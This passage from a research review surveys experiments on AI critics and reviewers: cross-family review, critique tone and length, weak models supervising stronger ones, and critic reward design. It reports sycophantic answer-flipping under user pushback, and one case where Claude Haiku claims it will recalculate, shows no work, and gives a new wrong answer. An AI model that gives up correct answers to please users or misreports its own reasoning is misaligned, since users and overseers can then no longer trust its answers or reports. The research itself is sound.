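For a list of errors, precision is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. A reviewer can raise recall by reporting everything, at the cost of precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

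F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Song calculated these scores for each review and then averaged them. All the fresh-session and outside reviewers in this table saw only the text.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
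| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had reported a clear benefit from reviewing in a fresh session, based on the first of three runs. That benefit fits Tsui's finding that models correct errors more readily when someone else seems to have made them, but over all the usable data the fresh session led by only 1.5 points, well within the noise.

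The best outside reviewer did find more errors of every type. The next table gives the share of planted errors each reviewer found in an average review. In this comparison, the two outside reviewers also saw the original request.

| Planted error | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 48% | 35% | 58% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 33% | 53% |
| Context not handled | 13% | 9% | 26% |
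| Recoverability gap | 19% | 7% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 17% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both unrelated to Claude, but GPT-5.4 did better than the fresh-session Claude on every row and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. Coming from another developer was clearly not enough to make a reviewer better. GPT-5.4's lead may reflect its ability more than its independence, and Song's design cannot separate the two.

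On code, the fresh-session Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, 40.7% to 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% recall against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). Claude reviewed the code without seeing the original request. When GPT-5.4 also worked without it, its F1 was 29.8%. Song suggests that Claude may understand its own programming habits better than another model does. The scoring may also have hurt GPT-5.4's results, because it counted any real bug that Claude had introduced by accident as a false alarm.

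The results for tutorials were the opposite, and they are the study's best evidence for using an outside reviewer. All six outside conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while the four Claude conditions scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Greater ability is a less likely explanation here, because even the weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than Claude. The scoring program may have lowered the fresh-session score, since it looked for Korean keywords and many of those reviews were in English, but the other Claude reviews were mostly in Korean and did no better.

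Reviewers from another family also made mistakes that a reviewer from the same family might have avoided. A keyword search linked 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool specific to Claude did not exist. An actor that followed such a comment would remove something correct.

In the first run, a fresh-session Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh-session Claude reviews found 64. A single GPT-5.4 review also found 64. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding a better reviewer.

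These numbers are less reliable than they look. Nobody checked the scoring program by hand, and it could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. Also, only transcribed summaries of the Claude reviews remain. Song excluded one run because its findings appeared in the script that had created the files.

### Changing family and size separately

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, come closer to separating the effect of model family from that of ability. Their models had to decide whether a set of passages supported or refuted each of 300 claims, or whether the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. Qwen 3.5 27B first judged the claims alone and was right on 156. Separately, the same model quoted passages for and against each claim. An auditor judged what each quotation showed, without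 seeing which side had quoted it, and a program worked out a verdict from these judgments. This verdict replaced the first one if the auditor had accepted enough evidence.

The researchers kept everything else the same and changed the auditor. Their counts give the repair and damage figures directly.

| Auditor | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts damaged | Right after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
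| Qwen 3.5 27B, the same model | 28 of 144 | 8 of 156 | 176 of 300 |
| Gemma 4 31B, another family | 27 of 144 | 6 of 156 | 177 of 300 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller sibling | 37 of 144 | 7 of 156 | 186 of 300 |

An auditor of similar size from another family made almost no difference. The smaller sibling did best, though its 3.3-point lead over the 27B auditor was just within the noise.

The models' errors help explain this. When each model gave verdicts alone, the error consistency κ was 0.78 between Qwen 27B and Gemma, but only 0.52 between the two Qwen models. For example, one claim stated that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence included the jail term but not the names. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, while both larger models labelled the evidence insufficient, so the models split by size rather than family in this case.

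That doesn't make a small model from the same family a good choice in general. Qwen 9B was right on 186 claims by itself, as many as the 27B model got right with the 9B auditor's corrections. The 9B model may have done well because, like the human annotators, it was more willing to decide, and because the researchers had developed their prompt with it.

Tan and colleagues also varied size and family, with a different kind of detector. They trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity as it processed answers by Qwen2.5-7B, to tell right answers from self-consistent errors. Its score was how often it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers using 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models both scored 0.81, and those using the roughly 70-billion-parameter versions both scored 0.87. When the researchers combined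 each classifier with a detector on Qwen2.5-7B itself, Llama led by about 0.01 at both sizes. On this one set of science questions, using a different family helped much less than using a larger model.

### What the actor does with the review

Even a reviewer that finds more errors can make the final answer worse if the actor trusts it too much. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions from the same evidence, with and without a message containing another model's answer and reasoning. Of the 2,667 answers that were right without the message, 297 were wrong with it. In the worst combination of model and test, 32% of the right answers became wrong. The researchers examined 82 such cases, and in 77 the model had copied the wrong answer from the message.

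Labeling a message as unverified tool output, or giving no source, made no detectable difference to how often the models abandoned a right answer. Messages that correctly located the error helped most, while those that pointed to the wrong place brought no improvement. These results suggest that a comment's content matters more than its stated source, but they do not test whether a model can more easily act on comments from a model in its own family. Some translation experiments do compare revisions after self-critique with revisions after another model's critique.

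Jin and colleagues also tested their verifiers in a five-round loop, in which each model used its own verdicts and explanations as feedback. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9% of their wrong first answers, and the verifier ended up approving most of the rest.

The researchers then replaced the verifier with a stricter procedure that used the same model. The model answers the question afresh and, if the two answers disagree, identifies one visible feature that would distinguish them. It then checks the image for that feature without seeing either answer. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier approved at some point in the loop fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The stricter procedure prevented the loss in accuracy, but final accuracy was 41.27%, almost exactly the same as at the start.

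## The same criticism in a different tone and at a different length

When two critics lead to different revisions, the cause could be the faults they found or the way they described them. An instruction to be harsh or gentle, like those in SCALAR's five strategies, can change both. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tried to separate the two in machine translation. They told a model to reword critics' existing comments without changing the score, the main fault or the recommendation.

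### One comment in several versions

Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated 1,000 English sentences from the British parliament's records into German, Spanish and Chinese. They also translated 1,000 German sentences from the Bundestag's records into English, Spanish and Chinese. Each model then acted as critic of the translations by all seven, including its own. The critic saw the source sentence and the translation, but no human translation to compare it with. Its prompt asked only for a score out of 100, so the comments are whatever explanation the critic added. The model that wrote the translation read the score and the comment, and could revise its translation or leave it alone.

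For the main comparison, GPT-OSS-20B reworded 29,400 of the comments, 100 for each combination of actor, critic and translation direction. One comment was about a German passage on heart disease. The passage compares heart disease with all other causes of death combined and describes it as preventable for almost everyone. The actor had written "more than any other single factor" and "almost preventable in everyone", and the critic gave the translation 75. In paraphrase, the actor could receive any of these versions:

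| Version | Comment |
|---|---|
| Original | The main idea is there, but the comparison should be with all other causes combined, and the last sentence changes the emphasis. The score of 75 reflects a correct idea with inaccuracies and awkward phrasing. |
| Short | 75/100. Two meanings are wrong: "than all others combined" and "preventable for almost all people". Revise those phrases. |
| Long | The opening is right. The comparison is too weak, and here are the German phrase, its meaning and your version. The last sentence is awkward and suggests something else, and here are both versions again. A score of 75 is fair because the message is understandable, but both places need revision. |
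| Labelled fields | Overall: acceptable, with notable inaccuracies. Reasons: core message correct, comparison too weak, last sentence changed. Recommendation: revise both. Rating: 75/100. |

Other versions put the comment in a single paragraph or made its tone positive, neutral or negative. Liu and colleagues scored the revisions with xCOMET, a program that predicts how good a translation is, and multiplied its scores by 100.

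| What the actor received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No comment, translation left as it was | 83.46 |
| Original comment | 82.13 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |
| Labelled fields | 83.69 |
| Single paragraph | 83.43 |
| Short | 83.30 |
| Long | 80.67 |

The averages for untouched translations and original comments cover the full set of sentences, while the other averages cover only the reworded comments. Small differences between the two groups of averages therefore mean little.

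### Weak evidence about tone

Kind and harsh comments led to almost the same score. Neutral comments did about 1.8 points better than either, but rewriting the comments may have changed more than their tone, so this difference may not be a good reason to have critics write plainly.

Two models checked 84 of the rewrites, and a third settled their disagreements. By a strict standard, only 7 of the 12 negative rewrites preserved the original criticism, compared with 63 of the other 72. In one case, the critic had given a translation 95 out of 100 and mentioned only a minor point of style, but the negative version read like a generally unfavourable judgment. An actor could reasonably respond by changing a nearly perfect translation. Some of the loss under negative comments may therefore come from a change in severity, which is part of the content.

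Rewriting a comment can lower scores even when the tone stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested rewrites that stayed close to the original wording, and revisions based on them scored 1.87 points lower than revisions based on the original comments for the same examples, a drop about as large as the gap between the neutral and negative tones. The same model rewrote the comments in all three tones, which should cancel some of this effect, but only if its accidental changes were similar for each tone.

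The layout results are another reason for caution. Labelled fields and a single paragraph are opposite ways to organise a comment, yet both scored more than a point above the original comments. On a smaller set, labelled fields scored no better than the originals under a second scoring program, MetricX-24. The tone results come from xCOMET alone, and no human graded the revisions.

In a related test of the tone of questions, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put polite, rude, flattering or threatening phrases in front of 570 multiple-choice questions and ran each version ten times. GPT-4o scored 81.0% with both polite and rude phrases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.9% with polite phrases and 90.3% with rude ones. Extreme wording mattered more for some models. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's from 70.9% to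 60.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threats.

In an earlier test by the same researchers, GPT-4o scored 84.8% on 50 questions with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. When they repeated the test in 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%. The models in these tests answered with a single letter and had no earlier answer to revise, so the results may not apply to critiques. They do suggest that a tone effect in one model is a poor basis for advice about another.

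### Short comments, long comments and no comments

The result for detail is stronger. Short comments beat long ones in all 42 combinations of actor and translation direction, by 2.63 points on average. Short comments also did better under MetricX-24 on a smaller set, by 0.54 points on that metric's scale.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the rewriting model had caused the difference by asking critics to write short or long comments themselves. Short comments still averaged 1.15 points higher, 68.42 to 67.27. Both averages are much lower than in the main experiment because this test used a different mix of models and directions. The critics could also reach different judgments under the two prompts, so this test no longer held the criticism fixed.

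It is less clear that short comments are better than the ones critics normally write. On 1,800 examples from two translation directions, revisions averaged about 82.0 with the original comments, and 79.4 with either shortened versions or near-copies of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may draw the actor's attention to more things to change. In the heart disease example, the long comment discusses a part that was already right and defends the score, neither of which helps fix the two phrases. Another possibility is that short comments resemble the direct instructions that models learn to follow in training. Among comments of the same type, length had almost no relationship with the score, but the researchers did not compare the short and long types at equal length, so they cannot separate these explanations.

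Even the short comments did not improve the translations on average. Translations revised after short comments scored 83.30, slightly below the 83.46 for untouched translations. Labelled fields and neutral wording led to scores above the untouched average, but by only 0.23 and 0.04 points, and on a different set of sentences. The original comments lowered scores by 1.33 points overall. Giving the actors a second attempt does not by itself explain this loss, because their scores rose by 0.39 points on 2,700 examples when they produced a second version with no feedback.

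The results varied greatly by translation direction. Criticism raised the scores of German-to-Chinese translations by 3.29 points, from 70.89, but lowered those of English-to-Spanish translations by 5.01, from 87.63. As in earlier experiments, criticism was more harmful when the drafts were better. In the smaller comparison, a second round of criticism also lowered scores, from about 82.0 to 78.8 with the original comments.

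Self-critique had the lowest average of any choice of critic, at 81.40. Only one of the seven actors, Qwen2.5-7B, improved by reading its own comments, and only by 0.23 points. The best outside critic for each actor and direction averaged 83.32, but the researchers picked these critics after seeing the results, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance. The average over all outside critics comes to about 82.25, less than a point above self-critique and still below the unrevised translations.

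### A verdict and an explanation in mathematics

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* that detailed criticism helped more than a bare "wrong" in mathematics, so extra detail doesn't make criticism worse in general. Their main purpose was to train models with critiques, using a method they call Critique-GRPO, but they first compared three kinds of comment on problems that the models kept getting wrong.

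The first actor was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained on 4,000 problems by rewarding right answers. It still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of those problems. After each failed answer, it received one of these comments and tried again:

- a statement that the solution was incorrect;
- the same statement with the correct final answer;
- a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o.

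The bare verdict repaired 2.09% of the wrong answers, and adding the correct answer repaired 1.98%. The critique repaired 36.47% of the wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique, but those were only 60% of all wrong answers. If the rest are counted as unrepaired, the critique's repair rate is about 22%. The next table shows the same conversion for two other actors.

| Actor | Bare verdict | Verdict and correct answer | Critique, where usable | Critique, all wrong answers |
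|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2.1% | 2.0% | 36.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.6% | 3.9% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 3.3% | 3.7% | 10.6% | 5.3% |

The paper also reports that critiques fixed 55% of the questions Qwen2.5-7B had failed, using a more generous measure that counts a question as fixed if any of its four wrong answers became right. For Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length before it answers, the advantage of an explanation was much smaller. It had also failed only about 150 problems, which were probably harder.

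A sample critique shows what the explanation adds. The actor was given a cone with a sphere inside it that touches the base and sides, and whose surface area equals the area of the base. It had to find the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip. It correctly worked out that the base's radius is twice the sphere's, but used a wrong formula to relate the sphere to the cone's height, and got 0. In its critique, GPT-4o approved the correct step, rejected the formula, and told the actor to find the height from the radius of the circle that fits inside the cone's triangular cross-section. It also gave the final answer, 7/25.

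The leaked answer can't explain the whole advantage of critiques like this one, since the answer alone was no better than the bare verdict. The answer helped surprisingly little. Gong and colleagues found that models often copied even wrong answers from messages, but this actor was told the right answer and almost always ended with a wrong one. The actor may have mostly ignored very short comments, or the prompt may have led it to rework the problem without using the answer. In either case, the 2% would partly reflect how this actor handled short messages, and a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

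### When detail helps

The two experiments don't conflict, because their short comments contain very different amounts of information. The short translation comment identifies both faulty phrases and gives their correct meaning, so the actor has nearly everything it needs. The short mathematics comment is only a verdict, which doesn't locate the error or suggest a method. A longer translation comment therefore mostly adds support for a correction that is already complete, while the longer mathematics critique provides the correction itself. Small models showed the same progression in the tests with planted errors.

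The two settings also differ in how much harm a comment can do. Zhang and colleagues revised only wrong answers, so no comment could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the translations were already good, so any extra comment could prompt an unnecessary change that made one worse. More detailed criticism could therefore fix more errors in both settings and still lower the average quality of the translations.

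In Critique-GRPO's training runs, more detailed feedback helped up to a point. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with feedback of different lengths, then tested it without critiques on eight sets of questions. The model averaged 41.2% after ordinary reward training. Adding revisions guided by a seven-token verdict raised the average to 44.6%. Critiques of about 683 tokens raised it to 47.1%, but critiques of about 2,079 tokens raised it only to 46.0%. The difference between the last two is small, but it fits the translation result. The verdict alone produced more than half of the largest gain.

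Detail also has to be correct. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,914 faulty programs and had five models repair them with different kinds of feedback. The models repaired 53.1% of the programs when told only that the code was wrong. Advice from GPT-4o-mini raised that rate to 62.9% when the critic had seen a correct solution, but lowered it to 48.8% when it had not.

The bare verdict worked far better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where it repaired about 2%. An actor needs little explanation when it can find the error by looking again, and many of the faulty programs contained small errors that Dai and colleagues had introduced on purpose. The actor had failed each of Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems four times.

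Shortening can also remove the most important detail. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a search in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program that makes several calls to language models. On an artificial text-classification task, the best program reached 57.0% accuracy when the model was given full records of each run, and 41.0% when it was given only scores. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered accuracy to 34.9%, probably because the summaries hid which call had failed, so the model made broad changes where a small repair would have been enough. A useful short comment therefore has to keep the location of the error, as the comments in the translation experiment usually did.

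### Challenges with no criticism in them

When a critic gives no reasons and sometimes challenges right answers, the actor has to decide whether to believe it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tasks and then received one of five challenges. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

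| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| A user with a linguistics PhD disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" almost tripled the loss caused by the question alone. The added words are not rude, but they tell the model its answer is wrong, so the two prompts differ mainly in content. The plain disagreement also did as much damage as the appeal to the teacher's authority.

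All ten models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6.4 points because about 88% of its answers had been right at first. Changing a wrong multiple-choice answer can also produce another wrong answer. The models had at most 200 tokens for each reply, and half of their replies to the challenge had 36 words or fewer. Lee's later results suggest that replies this short miss many possible corrections.

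Newer small models still give up right answers easily. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated a challenge over nine turns. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% with "You are wrong", but only from 30.3% to 24.6% with "Think again". Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions. The models replaced about 42% of their right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, the challenge would raise accuracy only for a model whose first answers were right less than about a quarter of the time.

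The two models also responded differently to tone. Qwen gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, while Llama did the reverse. That difference may depend on the wording of the challenges. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) used five paraphrases of each type of challenge and found that a reversal between types persisted in three of four models. In the fourth, Llama-1B, an earlier result had depended on the exact wording.

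Pressure can also correct more answers than it spoils. *PARROT* (2025) summarises SycEval, a 2025 test with maths and medical questions, in which most of the answers that changed after a user's rebuttal went from wrong to right. Whether this happens depends partly on what the actor does after the challenge. Huang and Zhang studied this with an arithmetic task in which a model updates two counters over many rounds and decides whether one ends above a given number.

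When the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. It usually redid the calculation. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies contained new numerical work. Under most of the polite challenges, 70 to 91% did, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the actor whose scores varied with tone in SCALAR, mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When the user expressed confidence in the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

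In one case, Haiku had correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5 (its true value was 87). After the user disagreed, Haiku wrote that it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation, and gave a new value of 94. A critic loop that checked only whether the actor said it had reconsidered would miss this.

Huang and Zhang also tested insults on moral questions with no agreed right answer. The insults "Your answer is so stupid" and "You are so stupid", and the question "Are you sure?", each changed the models' verdicts by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Polite but firmer objections changed them by 7.5 to 8.8 points, and opposing opinions by 12 to 13. Rudeness alone had less effect than politely saying the answer was wrong. The newest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, changed its usual verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

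Making a model more stubborn is a poor remedy if it also blocks good corrections. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning first, Lee changed the model's internal activity so that it never gave up a right answer, but its repair rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5% and accuracy did not improve. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short. Apologetic wording is also a poor sign that a model has given in. When OLMo-2 7B, another small model, had room for a full reply, it opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but gave up only 20% of its right answers.

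## Weak critics, and critics trained for the model they advise

Actors that resist bad advice tend to resist good advice too, so another way to improve a critic loop is to improve the critic. This is hardest when the critic is weaker than the actor. Researchers study that case by using a small model in place of a person who has to supervise a stronger model.

### What a weak critic needs to know

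*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticising is easier for a supervisor than labelling questions or judging answers. To label a question, the supervisor has to solve it, and to judge an answer, it has to know whether all of it is right. A critic only has to give a useful hint, for example that the answer ignores a condition or skips a boundary case. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to correct the answer. The critique can miss some errors, as long as it doesn't mislead the model.

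They tested this on two strong models without training them. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, revised its answers to GPQA Diamond and IFEval after comments from the 3.8B Phi-4-mini. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 60 AIME problems after comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% of the problems by itself.

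The results use a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k final answers is right. Each revised answer requires the strong model to answer twice, plus a critique, so the table compares one revised answer with two plain ones, and eight with 16.

| Test | One plain answer | One revised answer | Any of two plain answers | Any of eight revised answers | Any of 16 plain answers |
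|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 62.1% | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 68.0% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Only the first two columns apply to a user without the correct answers, because that user can't tell which of several answers to keep. In those columns, the weak critic increased the number of correct answers by about three out of 198 on GPQA Diamond and two out of 60 on AIME. Plain sampling did better than the loop on AIME at both sizes. This comparison slightly understates the loop's results because it ignores first answers that were right before revision. IFEval is the only test on which the loop clearly beat extra sampling.

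Even there, the critic may not have caused the gain. Jin and colleagues did not have the strong model revise without a critique, and a model that rereads its answer may correct excessive length without help. They did test how much the quality of the critique matters by giving all of Phi-4's first answers to a question the same critique. Where such critiques existed, the "best" was one that had previously led to a repair and the "worst" was one that had led to damage. With 16 answers per question, the GPQA Diamond score was 92.4% with the best critiques and 83.3% with the worst, which was just below plain sampling. On IFEval, the scores were 90.9% and 88.0%, and even the lower one was ten points above plain sampling. This suggests that much of the IFEval gain came from revision itself, though some questions may have had no damaging critique to choose.

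Choosing the best critique also requires knowing the correct answers. Reusing one randomly chosen critique for all 16 answers gave a score of 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 90.4% when each answer had its own critique. Useful comments therefore partly carry over to other answers.

### Training the strong model on critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models so that they would no longer need the critic. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, works as follows.

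1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful according to a rubric.
5. A frozen copy of the strong model, the teacher, reads the question and the critique, while the student reads only the question. Both go through the original answer token by token and assign probabilities to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
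6. The updated model writes new answers, with new mistakes for the critic to find, and the cycle repeats.

For a question x, an answer y and a critique f, the student minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the critique warns that the answer ignored a condition, for instance, the teacher should give a lower probability to the words that ignored it. The student learns to do the same without the warning.

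Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. For the reasoning test, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a 1.7B critic on 129 GPQA questions and then answered 121 others. Its average score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training but fell to 39.3% by the end. However, the share of questions it got right at least once in eight attempts was highest at the end.

The filter weakens the case for this method as a form of weak supervision. Step 4 requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which the weak supervisor supposedly can't tell. If correct answers are available, the obvious alternative is to reward the strong model directly for reaching them. Jin and colleagues compare the trained models' scores only with their scores before training, so direct training might have done as well or better.

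### A small critic for a customer-service agent

A weak critic can judge an action more easily when it can compare the action with a written rule. In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon used small Qwen3 models to supervise Claude Sonnet 4. On τ-bench, Claude handles airline and retail customers, and succeeds only if the company's records are exactly right at the end. On UserBench, it works out what the user wants and recommends travel options. The best option scores 1, an acceptable but worse one 0.8, and a wrong one 0.

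The critic comments only at important moments, such as when Claude is about to cancel a flight or make a final recommendation. It checks whether Claude is allowing something that the rules or the user's preferences forbid, or refusing something valid because of a rule that doesn't exist. Claude reads the comment and can change the action before it takes effect.

| Critic | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline | UserBench, average score |
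|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.4% | 0.328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 49.2% | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 52.8% | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 52.8% | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 54.0% | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 54.4% | 0.418 |

The 8B model was a better critic of Claude than Claude was of itself, although Claude is far more capable. Claude could be missing the same mistakes as a critic that it makes when answering, or the difference could come from how often each critic objected. The airline results are weak evidence for either explanation because they cover only 50 tasks, and the 8B critic's gain there was six more successes in 250 runs. The retail results are firmer evidence, with 23 more successes in 575 runs.

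To train the 8B critic, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt tasks from existing dialogues and had Claude attempt each one five times without a critic. They kept the tasks it failed at least twice and ran those again with the critic. When a run succeeded and the critic had objected at least once, they used the critic's comments from that run as training examples. The fine-tuned 8B critic matched the untrained 32B one on τ-bench and beat it on UserBench, even though a successful run can contain bad comments.

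Outside developers cannot train Claude directly, which is the main reason to train a critic instead. The nearest comparison is an open 70B agent that another group trained on synthetic customer dialogues. It scored 67.1% on retail and 45.2% on airline, below Claude without a critic, but it started as a weaker model. Claude can't repeat a whole conversation with a real customer, but it could draft several actions before each booking and take the most common one. The experiment doesn't include that baseline.

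### Why a critic needs a reward for its verdicts

Fine-tuning on successful runs teaches a critic to imitate its own better comments. Reinforcement learning goes further. The critic writes many comments, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The natural reward is the actor's success after revision. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that training on this reward produces critics that are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

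They tried three rewards with Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic on GSM8K, keeping the actor fixed. One gave 1 point if the revised answer was right. Another was the change in correctness from the first answer to the revised one. These two encourage the same behaviour because they differ only by the first answer's score, which the critic cannot affect. Both lowered the damage rate but barely improved the repair rate, because the critic learned to leave answers alone.

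The remaining reward paid 1 point for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and nothing if the revised answer was wrong. It raised the repair rate but did little to reduce damage. Applying the break-even rule to a single answer helps explain why. Suppose that a critic believes an answer is right with probability q, and that an objection would repair a wrong answer with probability a and damage a right one with probability b. Objecting raises expected accuracy only if

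(1 − q)a > qb

The repair reward subtracts only 0.2 points for damage, so objecting raises the critic's expected reward whenever (1 − q)a > 0.2qb. This is true even when the expected damage is almost five times the expected repair.

Under all three rewards, critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages, after it has learned the format from example critiques.

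- In stage one, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the first answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The actor's revision doesn't count.
- In stage two, the critic earns 1 point if the revised answer is right, plus a weighted bonus for a correct verdict.

Each stage also penalizes moving too far from its starting model, so that stage two does not erase what stage one taught. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in both roles. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the outcome of the revision, and AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra test.

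| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | |
| Trained on example critiques only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

The separate first stage made only a small difference. With the 3B models, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH, and skipping stage one lowered this to 47.6%. Keeping both stages but removing the verdict bonus and the penalty from stage two lowered it to 47.3%. Rewarding correct verdicts at some point in training appears to matter more than doing so first.

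Xi and colleagues also compared the method with training the actor, which few studies of critics do. Rewarding the 7B actor directly for right answers raised its accuracy on MATH by only four points, to 49.8%, and a majority vote among 12 of its answers reached 56.8%. SCoRe, which trains an actor to correct itself without a separate critic, reached 56.5%. The critic loop scored 58.4% with three model calls. A better recipe for training the actor directly might have closed the gap, but in these results the critic raised accuracy more than extra sampling did.

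### A 7B critic with a 72B actor

The gains shrank when the trained 7B critic advised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, a gain of about six questions. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that the critic had not trained on, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Critics trained by the other methods added at most 0.4 points on either test.

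The actor left few errors to repair on MATH-500 but many on TheoremQA. The trained critic gave the right verdict on 46.6% of the TheoremQA answers, about twice the rate of the other critics, whose 21 to 23% is roughly what a critic would score by approving every answer. A critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.6%. Depending on how many right answers it approved, the trained critic must have detected between 32% and 59% of the errors. Since accuracy rose by only two points, the larger problem probably came after detection, either because the 7B critic could not suggest a useful correction or because the actor could not carry it out.

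The gain was larger with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the actor. Its accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 29.8% after comments from a critic that gave correct verdicts on only 24% of the answers. Full Critique-RL training doubled the critic's share of correct verdicts but raised the actor's accuracy only to 30.4%. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with the critic's judgment and may have come from giving the actor a second attempt.

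### Rewarding only the final outcome

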